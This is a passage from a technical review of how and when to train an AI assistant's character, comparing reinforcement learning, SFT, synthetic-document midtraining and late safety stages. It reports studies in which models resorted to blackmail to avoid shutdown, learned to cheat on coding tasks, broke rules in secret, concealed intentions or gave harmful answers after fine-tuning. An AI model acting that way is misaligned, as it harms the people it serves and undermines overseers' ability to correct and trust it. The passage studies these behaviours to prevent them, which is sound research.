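A stage of reinforcement learning may do little damage even when the reward is strong enough to teach a new skill. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time and measured how performance changed on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety datasets. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

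The table gives their results for the two larger models. In each cell, the first number is the gain on the trained task and the second is the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Trained task | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
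| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the current version of the model has just written. SFT raises the probability of someone else's text, however unlikely the model was to write it, and so makes the model's usual answers less likely. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. This may also help preserve character, because if a model writes its mathematical solutions in its own manner, rewarding the correct ones also reinforces that manner.

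One illustration uses a model whose output is a single number and whose probability curve has two humps, a large one for old behaviour and a small one for the new task. SFT corresponds to minimising the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the training data. By the time SFT covered 90 per cent of the new task, the curve had lost 12 percentage points of its overlap with the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning corresponds to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises output that the target would rarely produce. Reinforcement learning moved the small hump onto the new task and left the large one mostly intact. But when the new task was further from anything the model already did, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning too.

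GRPO differs from SFT in other ways that might have explained the result, so Chen and colleagues tested them separately. GRPO uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy. Removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. GRPO also compares each answer with its group's average. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without this comparison, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little.

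They also made SFT more like reinforcement learning by training the model only on correct answers it had written itself. When the starting model wrote all the answers in advance, forgetting remained severe. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and still matched or beat ordinary SFT on the trained task. For a developer who has to use SFT, generating new answers once per pass takes much less compute than doing so at every step. The results also mean that answers the model wrote at the start of a stage can stop matching its current outputs before the stage ends.

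Bhatia and colleagues, by contrast, credit the KL penalty with keeping values stable under PPO, and found that weakening it allowed more drift. The results probably differ because their reward put direct pressure on the values, whereas the reward used by Chen and colleagues was unrelated to the behaviours at risk, which left the penalty little drift to prevent. The penalty may also matter more outside reinforcement learning. *Objective Matters* (2026), which compares six fine-tuning objectives on the same data, reports that SFT and preference tuning cause persona drift in longer training and that a KL penalty reduces it.

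Reinforcement learning can still wear away some traits. The results in the table average refusal, knowledge and mathematics, so they could hide a loss in one of them, and they don't measure manner. Khursheed and colleagues taught models two arbitrary preferences, one for American companies and one for certain cheeses. Later reinforcement learning often eroded the preference for American companies even when no reward worked against it, while the cheese preference mostly survived. Personas can also fade during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

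### Whether character training resists corrupted data

If character training made a model harder to change in general, some later stages would need no remedy. Several groups have tested this by fine-tuning models on harmful material. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

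*Context Awareness* reports such a test on the eleven personas of Maiya and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned each Qwen persona separately on dangerous advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, then asked eight general questions 50 times each. Without character training, 7.0 per cent of answers scored 30 or less out of 100 for alignment. For the persona models, including the deliberately malicious one, the figure ranged from 4.4 to 6.0 per cent.

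These differences are uncertain. With 1,200 answers per persona, the gap between 7.0 and 6.0 per cent is about one standard error, and the uncertainty is larger still because the answers come from only eight questions. All eleven comparisons also use the same untreated model, so an unlucky result for that model would make every persona look protective. The average alignment scores are somewhat stronger evidence, at about 85 for every persona against 80 for the untreated model. But a judge that rates only how aligned an answer appears might overrate the malicious persona, whose constitution tells it to conceal its intentions.

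Llama gave more extreme results. The loving persona and the one devoted to human flourishing never scored below 50, but the sarcastic persona scored 30 or less on 17.2 per cent of answers. Character training can therefore make a model more vulnerable, and a result for one model doesn't carry over to another.

The design also made the personas easier to preserve. Each persona was a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the researchers froze while training a second adapter on the harmful advice. Ordinary later training, by contrast, can overwrite the weights that hold a character. *Context Awareness* also did not include models given the same amount of training on a neutral constitution, so the protection might come from extra fine-tuning of any kind. The researchers were still exploring such controls when readers asked about them.

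In a similar test at OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*) gave a model reinforcement learning in which 5 per cent of the data rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. On two health tests, its scores fell by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for a model that had not received the reinforcement learning. On three broader tests of alignment, its scores fell by 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

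The model thus learned the bad medical behaviour almost as thoroughly as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less. It is unclear how much of this protection came from the traits, because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might entrench good behaviour.

Khursheed and colleagues found a similar pattern when the later reward directly opposed the character. After 60 steps, their character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of requests in the rewarded format, compared with 82 per cent for the original model. By 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule. When the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks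 instead, the character-trained models learned to cheat on those tasks but cheated about half as often as the original model on a set of written tasks. Character training seems better at containing the effects of a contradiction than at preventing them, so a developer still has to find and remove the cause.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

The first step is to compare the scores of the checkpoints saved after each stage. Suppose the trait scores 80 per cent after character training, 77 after SFT on code, 48 after SFT on tutoring and 45 after RLVR. The tutoring stage accounts for 29 of the 35 points lost, so it should be investigated first. The small drops still matter in a long pipeline, since safety can erode over several successive fine-tuning tasks.

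Checkpoints saved during the suspect stage show when the trait was lost. Some should come very early, because the shift towards neutrality that Bhatia and colleagues observed was nearly complete after 9 per cent of training. Others should come near the end. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code learned the task before they became broadly misaligned, so stopping earlier kept the skill and avoided the misalignment. If the trait weakens only after the new skill has levelled off, shortening the stage may be enough to preserve it.

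Next, have a judge model label a sample of the stage's answers as showing the trait, showing its opposite or doing neither. For a preference stage, label the chosen and rejected answers separately. For reinforcement learning, sample several answers to each prompt and compare their trait scores $t$ with their rewards $r$. In an idealized model where training can adjust the probability of each answer freely, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the average trait score by

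$$\Delta \bar{t} \approx \eta \, \mathrm{Cov}(t, r)$$

A covariance near zero indicates neglect, and a negative one indicates contradiction. This check needs no extra training run, and it can expose conflicts that are not apparent from the prompts. For example, a program that checks only the final answer gives no reward to a reply that leaves the last step to the student. RLVR with this checker contradicts a habit of encouraging users to reason for themselves, even though none of its data mentions teaching.

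The model's written reasoning can provide another clue. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers, 92 per cent of the character-trained models' harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. A model that produces such arguments has probably not forgotten its rules, which suggests that the cause is contradiction.

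Labels and correlations only suggest a cause. A researcher can test it by returning to the checkpoint before the suspect stage and rerunning the stage with neutral examples in place of the suspected data. The replacement needs the same number of tokens, because training on fewer tokens would itself do less damage. If the trait now survives, the removed examples caused the loss.

A set of prompts may be causing a trait to fade even if the trait still fades after they are removed. Google DeepMind's team found that about 7 per cent of the prompts in its experiment, those where an answer mentioned a date, determined whether Gemini learned to doubt the year. Using Gemini's answers for just those prompts produced the habit, and using Olmo's answers for them prevented it. Dropping the prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because milder forms of the same behaviour remained in the other answers.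 The same happened with blackmail and a set of role-playing prompts.

A second rerun should therefore keep the suspect prompts but rewrite their answers to show the trait. The rewritten answers also add trait examples, which would help even if the cause were neglect. A third run controls for this by leaving the suspect answers unchanged and replacing the same number of neutral examples with trait examples.

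| Rerun of the suspect stage | Expected under neglect | Expected under contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral examples replace the suspect ones | Trait still fades | Trait survives, unless milder opposing examples remain |
| Rewritten answers replace the suspect ones | Trait recovers | Trait recovers |
| Trait examples replace neutral ones; suspect ones stay | Trait recovers about as well as with rewriting | Trait recovers less than with rewriting |

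Repeating at least one run with a different random seed shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. If the full stage takes too much compute to run three or four times, a shortened version works as long as it reproduces the original loss of the trait.

If the later stage neglects the trait, the developer can add trait replay, refresh the training answers during the stage, or move character training after it. If the stage contradicts the trait, the first step is to rewrite the opposing answers or correct the reward. When the product needs what the opposing data teach, the developer can keep the data and add an explicit request for a finished solution to the prompts, so that the model learns to give one only when a user asks.

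## Placing character training early, before the main post-training

If later stages don't cover a trait, developers can train it before those stages begin, while the model is still only a text predictor. They have other models write synthetic news articles, forum threads, research papers and stories about an assistant with the intended character. The model trains on these documents just as it trained on web pages, without a chat format. Developers usually do this in midtraining, though two research groups started at the beginning of pretraining.

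### How documents change the default assistant

To predict text well, a model has to learn how different kinds of speakers behave, including AI systems. Many of the AIs it reads about come from science fiction or safety research, where they deceive people or resist being shut down. Post-training later teaches the model to answer as an AI assistant, but the examples cover only some of the situations an assistant will meet. In the rest, the model may fall back on what it has read about AIs. Training it on documents about a better assistant can change what it falls back on.

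Training on documents about the assistant's character first may also change what a model learns from later examples. If the documents explain that the assistant is candid because it respects people's ability to decide for themselves, a few candid answers about money could then lead the model to adopt the whole character. A model trained without the documents might learn only to be candid about money.

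*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on the fallback by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. A model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered this rate to 31 per cent. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs instead of filtering, at about 1 per cent of all tokens, lowered it to 9 per cent.

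However, the documents closely resembled the test. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 questions, showing an AI that faced a similar situation and chose well. Misaligned choices also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on 1,503 questions for which they generated no documents. The model had therefore learned more than the answers to the questions covered by the documents, but the new questions had the same format and covered the same kinds of risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Alignment Pretraining* suspected that this similarity explained much of the effect.

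Anthropic's documents were much less similar to the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where the model handles a company's email, learns that it is about to be shut down, and finds evidence that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think the model therefore treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs in such stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a related test when the AI in it was not named Claude.

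Researchers trained base models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that act in keeping with it, then on a small set of ordinary chats. A large, carefully made set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories describe the character's reasons and inner state as well as its actions, which chat transcripts seldom do.

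A model trained on documents about a character can learn to describe the character's traits before it reliably shows them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with certain traits. Early versions could name the traits when asked for good principles but did not reliably show them in conversation. Anthropic's models also gave different answers depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so they had not fully learned to answer as the character in the documents. A developer therefore cannot rely on recall scores after the document stage and has to test behaviour too.

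### When later training supports the character

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* all went through the same SFT and DPO, with 150,000 safety examples in the SFT data. When Tice and colleagues then tested them with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The documents still made a difference after safety training, probably in part because the safety examples dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, while the test questions dealt with deception and power-seeking.

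Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the benefits of character training persist through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a model in the company's small Haiku class. One received only SFT on generic data, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless tasks. The other three first trained on constitutional documents, then received SFT on either the same generic data, high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents and the better SFT data persisted, and the researchers concluded that both combined well with reinforcement learning to give a better final model.

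But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so the reward pushed every version towards the behaviour the tests measured, and the baseline improved too. The first term in the equation for a training step was therefore helping to preserve the trait. The result shows that documents still add something when harmlessness training follows, but not whether their effect would survive a long run on mathematics or code. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

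The chat data used after early character training can determine whether that training has any visible effect. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10 per cent of their pretraining documents. After a marker that identifies it as the speaker, an assistant reflects on the preceding text in light of a constitution. For SFT, they used 300,000 conversations with answers in the same reflective voice.

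When Minder and colleagues kept the SFT prompts but used the original datasets' answers, the early training no longer gave a clear advantage on moral dilemmas. They call the missing step persona binding, meaning that the later chats have to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining. A developer who trains on character documents early and then uses an off-the-shelf chat dataset may see little benefit.

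Some of the character can carry over without chat examples, though. Another experiment removed every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model pretrained with the comments still cited those articles about 21 per cent as often as it did after full SFT, while a model with ordinary pretraining never cited them.

### When later training neglects the character

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of their documents about badly behaved AIs. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with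 no safety data.

On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions without matching documents. On five of seven chat tests, the good and bad documents produced similar scores. The good documents led to better scores on blackmail, but the bad ones led to better scores on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. On agent tasks, which tested for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three copies had indistinguishable average scores.

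On every chat test, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored at least as well as the copy with no documents, so some of the benefit of documents about well-behaved AIs must have come from something other than the good behavior they describe. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment makes the subject more salient to the model. Anthropic's experiment can't rule out this explanation because its baseline skipped the document stage.

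In OpenAI's experiment, alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. The copies may therefore have ended up close together partly because the copy trained without the documents caught up, and not only because the documents' effect washed out. Either way, the documents made little difference to the finished model, but trait replay would not necessarily have helped.

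A more direct test of wash-out used Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues published in May 2026. The method midtrains a model on documents about a written specification of the assistant's character, then applies SFT on answers that follow the specification. The specification in this test was a philosophy of impermanence, meant to make the model less inclined to harm people or leak data for its own goals. Li and colleagues released one Qwen3-32B model trained with both stages and another trained with SFT alone.

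*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that when both models trained further on harmless examples that Qwen had answered itself, the SFT-only model lost up to 88 per cent of its gains and the model with midtraining lost up to 39 per cent. Midtraining thus appears to have more than halved the maximum loss, but each figure comes from a single run. The comparison also lacked a model midtrained on unrelated documents, which would show whether the content of the documents mattered or just the extra training.

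The midtrained model was better than the SFT-only model in other ways before the further training began. It scored 56.6 per cent on GPQA, compared with 46.0 for the SFT-only model and about 70 for the original Qwen. Its average rate of misbehaviour was 4.3 per cent, compared with 12.3 for the SFT-only model. It leaked data less often (zero compared with 20 per cent) but took lethal actions more often (8.7 per cent compared with 4.7).

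Fine-tuning on only part of what the documents taught can also strengthen that part and weaken the rest. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about an invented programming language, Python 4, then fine-tuned them on examples that used four of its unusual rules and left out four others. In GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), 1,024 training examples raised use of the demonstrated rules from 76 to 91 per cent, while use of the omitted rules fell from 75 to 50 per cent. In a 12-billion-parameter model trained on fewer documents, use of the omitted rules fell from 48 to 9 per cent. These are coding habits rather than character traits, but training on a constitution carries the same risk if the chat data demonstrate only its easier parts.

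Further training on unrelated material can also affect values and refusal differently. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. Scores for following the constitution and for moral dilemmas fell in every model, but those with comments throughout pretraining kept their lead. Early training did not remove the need for replay to preserve refusal. Without replay, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent across the models. Replaying 3,000 safety examples during the chemistry training kept it at about 2 per cent and prevented most of the loss on the other tests.

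### When later examples fit two motives or favour the wrong one

Later training data may show the right actions without the reasons for them. To study this case, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that requires it to check each crew's qualifications and then give priority to crews that have had less work.

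The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher, mixed with an equal amount of general text. After ordinary instruction training, the model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. The researchers then tested it on voyages where the two favoured different crews. The model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a model midtrained on documents about cheap crews and 37 per cent for one midtrained only on general text. All three models were trained on the same task examples, so the documents had changed what the models learned from them.

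This advantage fell from 53 percentage points to 8 in the run already mentioned, where 2 per cent of the examples (164 of the 8,192) favoured the cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The charter model's rate fell to 13 per cent, and the rate of the model that had read only general text fell from 37 to 5 per cent. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the charter model's final rate only to 17 per cent.

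The change did not show in ordinary conversation, so a developer who tested only the model's stated values would have concluded that its character was intact. The models trained with and without the 164 examples showed about equal knowledge of the charter, recited its rules equally readily, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making money.

A few examples can also achieve much of what the documents do. When the 164 examples favoured the charter instead, the model trained only on general text followed it 77 per cent of the time, up from 37. In Gemma 3 27B, the same change raised the rate from 43 to 85 per cent, while 190 million tokens of charter documents without those examples raised it only to 75. If a developer can demonstrate a trait in a situation where it matters, it may be better to start with a small number of such examples than with a large set of documents.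 Documents are more useful for situations that the developer can't foresee or demonstrate.

Even there, the effect of the documents varies by model. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew appeared in the documents but never determined the choice in a training example. When all the training examples followed the charter, adding the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. Both models followed the other five rules, which the examples demonstrated, almost perfectly with or without the documents.

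Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 4 26B-A4B with rewards for correct assignments on voyages where the two motives agreed. Under SFT on such voyages, the charter documents had raised adherence from 20 to 40 per cent. After reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning, the difference was only about 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. With reasoning on, the documents gave a moderate benefit that shrank slightly during training. The model often considered the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Acting on either motive earned the same reward, and comparing prices may have been the easier way to earn it.

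In a replication by the same researchers, Model Spec Midtraining held up better when they replaced some of the SFT answers that followed the specification with answers that opposed it. With 2 per cent opposing answers, Qwen2.5-32B's misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model without midtraining. With 20 per cent opposing answers, it reached 67 per cent, the same as in the original Qwen. Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour rose more slowly and returned to its original level only when 80 per cent of the answers opposed the specification.

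The replication's result probably differed from the dispatchers' because the remaining 98 per cent of its examples actively supported the specification, whereas the dispatch examples were consistent with either motive.

The replication also tested whether documents change what later examples teach, or merely shift the trait on their own. Some documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and others linked it to America. Later SFT taught only the liking for cream cheese. If $T$ is the strength of the broader preference, the effect of combining the two stages is

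$$T_{both} - T_{SFT} - T_{documents} + T_{neither}$$

A positive value means that the documents and the SFT have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues calculated it for two preferences in six open models. Six of the twelve values were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. No model showed a strong effect for both preferences. The mechanism works in some models, but a developer can't assume it will work in a new one.

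### How early the training has to start

Minder and colleagues compared spreading comments throughout pretraining with introducing the same comments only in midtraining. Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Models that saw the comments from the start of pretraining scored better on following the constitution and made risky choices in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than models that saw them only in midtraining. The midtraining-only models were as good or better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

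The advantage on dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It might grow further at the scale of commercial models, but two experiments are too few to support a forecast. The results from the larger models also don't show how the method affects open-ended behaviour, because the researchers measured values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options.

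Tice and colleagues found a smaller benefit from starting at the beginning of pretraining. Adding their documents only in midtraining, the last 10 per cent of the training before SFT, gave most of the improvement. Their tests were closer to the documents than the moral dilemmas were to Minder and colleagues' comments, so late training may have been enough to teach the relevant choices. For most developers who adapt an open model, midtraining is the earliest option because someone else has already done the pretraining. The evidence for midtraining is strongest on situations similar to those in the documents.

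### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in their documents, later training and tests all at once.

| Study | Documents | Later training | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AIs in situations matched to the test questions | SFT and DPO with safety data | Two-choice questions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | Chat SFT, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Agent scenarios, including blackmail |
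| OpenAI | Taken from Tice and colleagues | Reasoning SFT and RLVR without safety data | Questions, chat and agent tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter for fictional dispatchers | Instruction SFT, then SFT or reinforcement learning on assignments | Assignments where motives disagree |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person comments on pretraining text | SFT in the same voice, then chemistry | Fixed-choice values tests and jailbreaks |

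Much of the disagreement between Tice and colleagues and OpenAI comes from how closely their tests resembled the documents. Both used the same documents and found the same ordering on the same questions, but OpenAI's differences shrank as the tests resembled the documents less. A developer who writes documents about specific situations should expect most of the benefit in those situations.

Distance can't explain why Anthropic succeeded with stories that had little to do with blackmail. On the blackmail test, though, the two laboratories' results agree more than their overall conclusions suggest. OpenAI's documents about good AIs also reduced blackmail, compared with either no documents or documents about bad AIs. The laboratories disagree mainly about how far the benefit extends to other behaviour.

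Later training probably explains some of the difference in persistence, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning reinforced the character and OpenAI's did not include it. But the fall in blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent came from training on documents followed by chat SFT, so harmlessness training can't have caused the initial benefit.

The content of the documents is another plausible cause. Anthropic wrote about Claude and the reasons for its behavior, whereas OpenAI used stories and articles about various fictional AIs. Experiments by Minder and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. When they rewrote their comments in the third person, a small model followed the constitution barely better than one with no comments. A model may learn less from descriptions of what some AI did than from text it can connect to its own role.

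Worked cases also help. Baines and colleagues replaced all the documents that walked through an assignment with general descriptions of the charter. Adherence in Gemma 3 12B rose from 22 to 37 per cent with the descriptions alone, compared with 65 per cent with worked cases. OpenAI's documents contained many decisions, so a shortage of cases is unlikely to explain its result. A shortage of text is not an obvious explanation either, since 14 million tokens of stories noticeably reduced misbehaviour at Anthropic.

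The missing experiment would train one model on each laboratory's documents and a third on an equal amount of neutral text, then give all three the same long run of mathematics and coding training, with no safety data. Testing the models before and after that run would show whether differences between them came from the documents' content or from the extra training, and whether a shrinking difference came from the trait fading or the baseline catching up.

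### What early training costs

The amount of text used varies by a factor of several hundred. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents across pretraining and midtraining; adding them only in midtraining would take 500 million. Minder and colleagues added 2.7 billion tokens of comments, or 0.55 per cent of their training data, but the 35-billion-parameter model that wrote the comments had to read parts of 51 million documents totalling about 55 billion tokens.

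Midtraining on a finished base model takes far fewer tokens. OpenAI used 340 million. Baines and colleagues used 190 million, from four passes over about 48 million tokens of distinct text, and added an equal amount of general text, for a total of 380 million. Anthropic has not published the token count for the documents that reduced the blackmail rate to 19 per cent.

Chat examples can work with even less data. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises users facing ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misbehaviour on three agent tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. This result can't be compared directly with those for the documents, because the tests and starting models differed. Anthropic found that the benefits of the two methods add up, but a developer with a small budget has good reason to try the conversations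 first.

Once a recipe worked, it usually reduced capability only slightly. Tice and colleagues' models lost at most 4 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks, and OpenAI found no significant differences on scientific questions or competitive programming. In Baines and colleagues' tests, general knowledge held steady, instruction-following fell slightly and the models refused somewhat more harmless requests.

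Finding a working recipe can take much longer than the training itself. Google DeepMind spent many weeks of staff time before getting a positive result, and often saw severe losses of capability. Midtraining then helped on most of the team's tests, and often added to the benefit of SFT. The team thinks starting from a pretrained model rather than a finished assistant helped, because training an assistant on documents can damage its ability to chat or call tools.

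The team also got better results after having a strong model criticise and rewrite each document, and after explaining in the source text how the traits trade off and when they don't apply. Repeated plots were a problem. In many early documents, a character criticised Gemini and then realised that Gemini had been right, which the team suspects taught a muddled lesson.

Early placement also means that any change to the documents requires repeating every later stage. Baines and colleagues avoided this in their reinforcement learning experiments by midtraining the base model and adding the resulting change in each weight to the corresponding weight of the released assistant. This method makes it possible to compare several sets of documents without repeating post-training. It can't show whether a character would survive post-training, so the final choice still needs at least one full run with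 the stages in their real order.

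## Placing character training last

If character training comes last, no later training can weaken the character, and a developer who revises it has to rerun only one short stage. Maiya and colleagues showed that this stage also works on a model someone else has finished training, so it doesn't need the original post-training data.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for leaving subjective training until late. Their pipeline at Amazon trains an open base model in eight stages and ends with RLHF. A model can learn to please a judge of open-ended answers without improving the answers. This is harder to do when a program tests its code. Chang and colleagues therefore put the most reliable rewards first and the preference reward last, to limit how long the model trains under a reward it can game. Character training often relies on the same kind of judge.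 Chang and colleagues also warn that their order doesn't protect earlier gains, so a character stage placed last can still undo what earlier stages taught, even though no later stage can weaken the character training itself.

### Reversing the order

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested order most directly in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks, one for capability and one for safety, in both orders. The three capability tasks were multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Two of the three safety tasks also had fixed answers. In ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic, and in BBQ, it answers questions designed to elicit stereotypes. In the third, SaFeRDialogues, the model learns to reply gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. Each stage ran for 100 steps,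 and each result is an average of three runs.

Across the nine pairs of tasks, final accuracy on the safety task averaged 95 per cent when safety training came last and 78 per cent when it came first. Final accuracy on the capability task averaged 66 per cent with safety last and 69 per cent with safety first. Putting safety last therefore raised safety accuracy by about 18 points and lowered capability accuracy by 3.5 points.

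Most of that gain came from three pairs, in which the safety task lost 38 to 47 points. In all three, both tasks used the same kind of answer, either a letter or a two-way choice. After training on yes-or-no questions about common sense, for example, the model recognised toxic statements 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The other six pairs lost at most 14 points. SaFeRDialogues, the only safety task with free-form replies and so the closest to character, lost 1 to 4. Nine pairs are too few to establish a rule, but later data may do most harm when its answers have a similar form to those that express the trait. If so, ordinary chat data would harm a conversational trait more than mathematics data would.

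Ung and colleagues attribute the forgetting to curvature, the $H$ in the equation for a training step. Training on ToxiGenQA and BBQ left the model at a sharper minimum than training on the capability tasks did, so the same change in the weights raised their loss more. Across the tasks, curvature accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in forgetting. If that holds for character, a developer could measure the curvature after each stage and train the behaviour with the highest curvature last.

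They also tried returning to the safety task in a third stage. Training on a random 5 per cent of the original safety examples, little more than 100, restored nearly all the lost accuracy and only slightly reduced performance on the capability task. This stage used less data but not less compute, since it still ran for 100 steps. A final stage apparently needs very few examples if the model has already learned the behaviour.

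When safety training can't come last, it still matters which task does. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* reports on two finished assistants, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, that trained on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Llama's attack success rate started at 6 per cent and ended between 20 and 52 per cent, depending on the order. On both models, the two orders that finished with science questions gave the highest final rates. Yet when Llama trained on the science questions first, its rate rose only to 10 per cent after that stage. Testing a later task on its own can therefore badly underestimate the damage it does at the end of a sequence.

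### The cost of a late safety stage

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how a late safety stage affects reasoning. Their main model, s1.1-32B, is a Qwen assistant further trained on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain uses long chains of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer, both in per cent.

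| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen assistant, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

In the first two rows, reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, which is why a developer might want a late safety stage. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by 7 points.

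SafeChain gave a worse trade-off between safety and capability on two other reasoning models. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 lost just 1 point on the science test GPQA, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 per cent. LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

These results show the harm from one kind of last stage. Huang and colleagues included no mathematics or science problems in it, and they did not try training on the same data before reasoning training. DirectRefusal repeats one brief thought a thousand times, which may simply have taught the model to stop thinking. Huang and colleagues also report no over-refusal rate to compare with the 0.8 per cent.

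### What developers do

Several published pipelines end with a stage for helpfulness, safety or style. DeepSeek's report on R1, as Huang and colleagues quote it, describes a second round of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 finishes with light reinforcement learning on safety, over-refusal and style, including some science and coding data to preserve reasoning.

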